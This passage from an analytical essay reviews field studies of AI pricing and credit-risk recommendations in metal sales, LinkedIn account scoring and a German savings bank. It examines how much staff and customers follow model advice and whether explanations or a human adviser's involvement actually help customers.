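The effect may be smaller than it appears. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's on 19.5% of lines when they saw the model's price and on 14.1% when they didn't, which is a small change. Customers were also more likely to accept lines whose price the salesperson had left alone (52% with the recommendation, 45% without), and a price change can't explain that gap. Salespeople chose which prices to change, so these lines are not strictly comparable, but a rough calculation suggests this selection could explain less than half of the gap. Some of the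 rest may be chance. Seeing the recommendation might have reassured salespeople and made them more persuasive, but the company sent its quotes by email and rarely negotiated.

Salespeople here had to price every request that came in, so they were less likely than staff at LinkedIn to shift effort between cases. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also found no sign that seeing a recommendation for one quote changed how a salesperson priced the next.

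The size of this gain can't be compared with LinkedIn's because the measures are too different. But if a recommendation without reasons can raise profit, LinkedIn's scores might have raised renewals without the explanatory sentences. Adding reasons might have persuaded more of the metal salespeople, some of whom thought the tool would suit other salespeople's clients better than their own. It might also have given the salespeople more to dispute, as happened at Tapestry.

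The researchers also simulated a system that sends routine quotes to the model and more complex ones to the salesperson. They estimated that it would earn 7.8% more than the salespeople alone, compared with 4.9% more if the model priced everything. For a company with enough data, deciding which quotes to send to the model may be more useful than explaining every price.

### From the banker to the customer

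An explanation that makes staff more confident may also affect the people they advise. None of these sales studies measured how confident representatives were or what they told customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this question by examining whether bank customers follow advice more readily when it comes from a person.

The researchers first had 27 bankers at a large German savings bank assess personal loans, with help from an AI that predicted defaults. The bankers had the final say and earned €10 for each of two randomly chosen recommendations that proved correct. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but were about as accurate.

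Research assistants then approached customers in two branches and gave them a notional €100 for each of ten loans. The loans were real and had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. Customers decided whether to invest in each loan, received advice, and decided again. The researchers paid a randomly chosen minority according to one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers in three groups. One group received advice from the AI alone, another from a banker working with the AI, and the third from the same banker with no mention of the AI.

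| Comparison | Difference in following the advice (points) |
|---|---|
| Banker with AI or AI alone, all loans | +15.5 |
| Banker with AI or AI alone, riskier loans | +21.3 |
| Banker with AI or AI alone, safer loans | +9.4 (not significant) |
| Banker with AI or banker without mention of AI | −5.4 (not significant) |

The two versions of the advice differed on some loans, and the main estimate adjusts for this. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from a banker with AI and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

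### Were customers better off?

Yang, Bauer and colleagues report that final payoffs were 44.92% higher with advice from a banker and AI than from the AI alone. The figure comes from a logarithmic scale on which losing a €100 stake counts almost seven times as much as doubling it. It therefore largely reflects how often customers avoided loans that defaulted, and doesn't mean they made 45% more money.

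The advice doesn't look helpful when measured in euros. Across all three groups, customers' first choices would have paid an average of €115 per loan, and their final choices €111. The published averages aren't split by group, so we can't tell from them how much better the customers with a banker did.

Both versions of the advice were right about seven of the ten loans, but they advised against some of the most profitable ones. By the study's payoff formula, a customer starting with €1,000 would have ended with about €1,112 by following every recommendation from the banker and AI, €1,075 by following the AI alone, and €1,116 by investing in all ten loans. Customers who particularly dislike losses may still have preferred to follow the advice, because it was against two of the three loans that defaulted.

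### Why customers followed a banker

Customers did not follow advice from a banker and an AI together more than advice from a banker alone, which suggests that they did not expect the combination to give better advice.

The wording is another possible explanation. The bank assured customers in both banker groups that the banker's pay was designed to serve their financial interests and gave the banker no reason to mislead them. Customers who got the AI's advice received no such assurance. A customer could reasonably give weight to that assurance, whether the recommendation came from a banker or the AI.

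The researchers therefore ran an online experiment and analyzed data from 87 participants, using similar descriptions and identical advice. Everyone learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed the banker with AI more often, by about 7 points. Beforehand, they had expected the banker with AI to be right 76% of the time and the AI alone 69%, but these expectations did not predict who followed the advice. Adjusting for them left the effect almost unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that beliefs about quality were not the main cause.

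Yang, Bauer and colleagues instead credit emotional trust, meaning how secure and comfortable people feel about relying on an adviser. Among participants who were unsure of their own choices, those with a banker reported more emotional trust, and people who reported more of it followed more advice. The evidence for this account is weaker because participants, like the Dutch police officers, rated their trust after making their decisions, which may have affected the ratings.

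The experiment also did not test whether a banker's confidence makes advice more persuasive to customers, and the researchers leave that question open. Customers read the advice on a screen and never met the banker, so they responded to the knowledge that a person was involved. The bankers had seen the AI's risk ratings but no reasons for them, so the study also didn't test whether explanations make advisers more convincing.

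### When persuasion would harm customers

If a banker's involvement makes customers follow 15.5 percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong, their share of correct decisions rises by 6.2 points when 70% of the advice is right and falls by 3.1 points when only 40% is right. As the loans showed, more correct decisions may still not bring in more money if the advice is right about small gains and wrong about large ones.

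Customers followed the banker most on riskier loans, where they probably found the advice hardest to judge. If the banker has also accepted the model's recommendation because its explanation sounded convincing, nobody has checked it. The customer may still trust it more, thinking that the banker reached the same conclusion independently. A bank could even gain this extra trust by having staff approve recommendations they have barely read.

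The savings bank paid its bankers for accurate recommendations, but many sales staff earn more when customers buy more. LinkedIn's model predicts whether a company will buy extra job slots, not whether it needs them. Suppose a company has ten slots and uses six. Its posts are getting more views, so the model gives it a high score. The representative sincerely tells the company that demand is growing and sells it five more slots. This sale would count as a success in LinkedIn's tests. The company may cut its order at the next renewal, but by then it has paid for a year of slots it didn't use.

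To find out whether explanations help its customers, a company would have to measure more than sales. For job slots, it could check how many of the extra slots customers used and whether they kept them the following year. For financial advice, a bank could reuse the German design with old loans, including some that the AI had misjudged. It could show the AI's reasons to a random half of its bankers and have all of them advise customers in person. If customers whose bankers saw the reasons avoided more of the AI's mistakes, the explanations would have protected them, but if they followed more of the bad advice, the bankers would have passed on unwarranted confidence.
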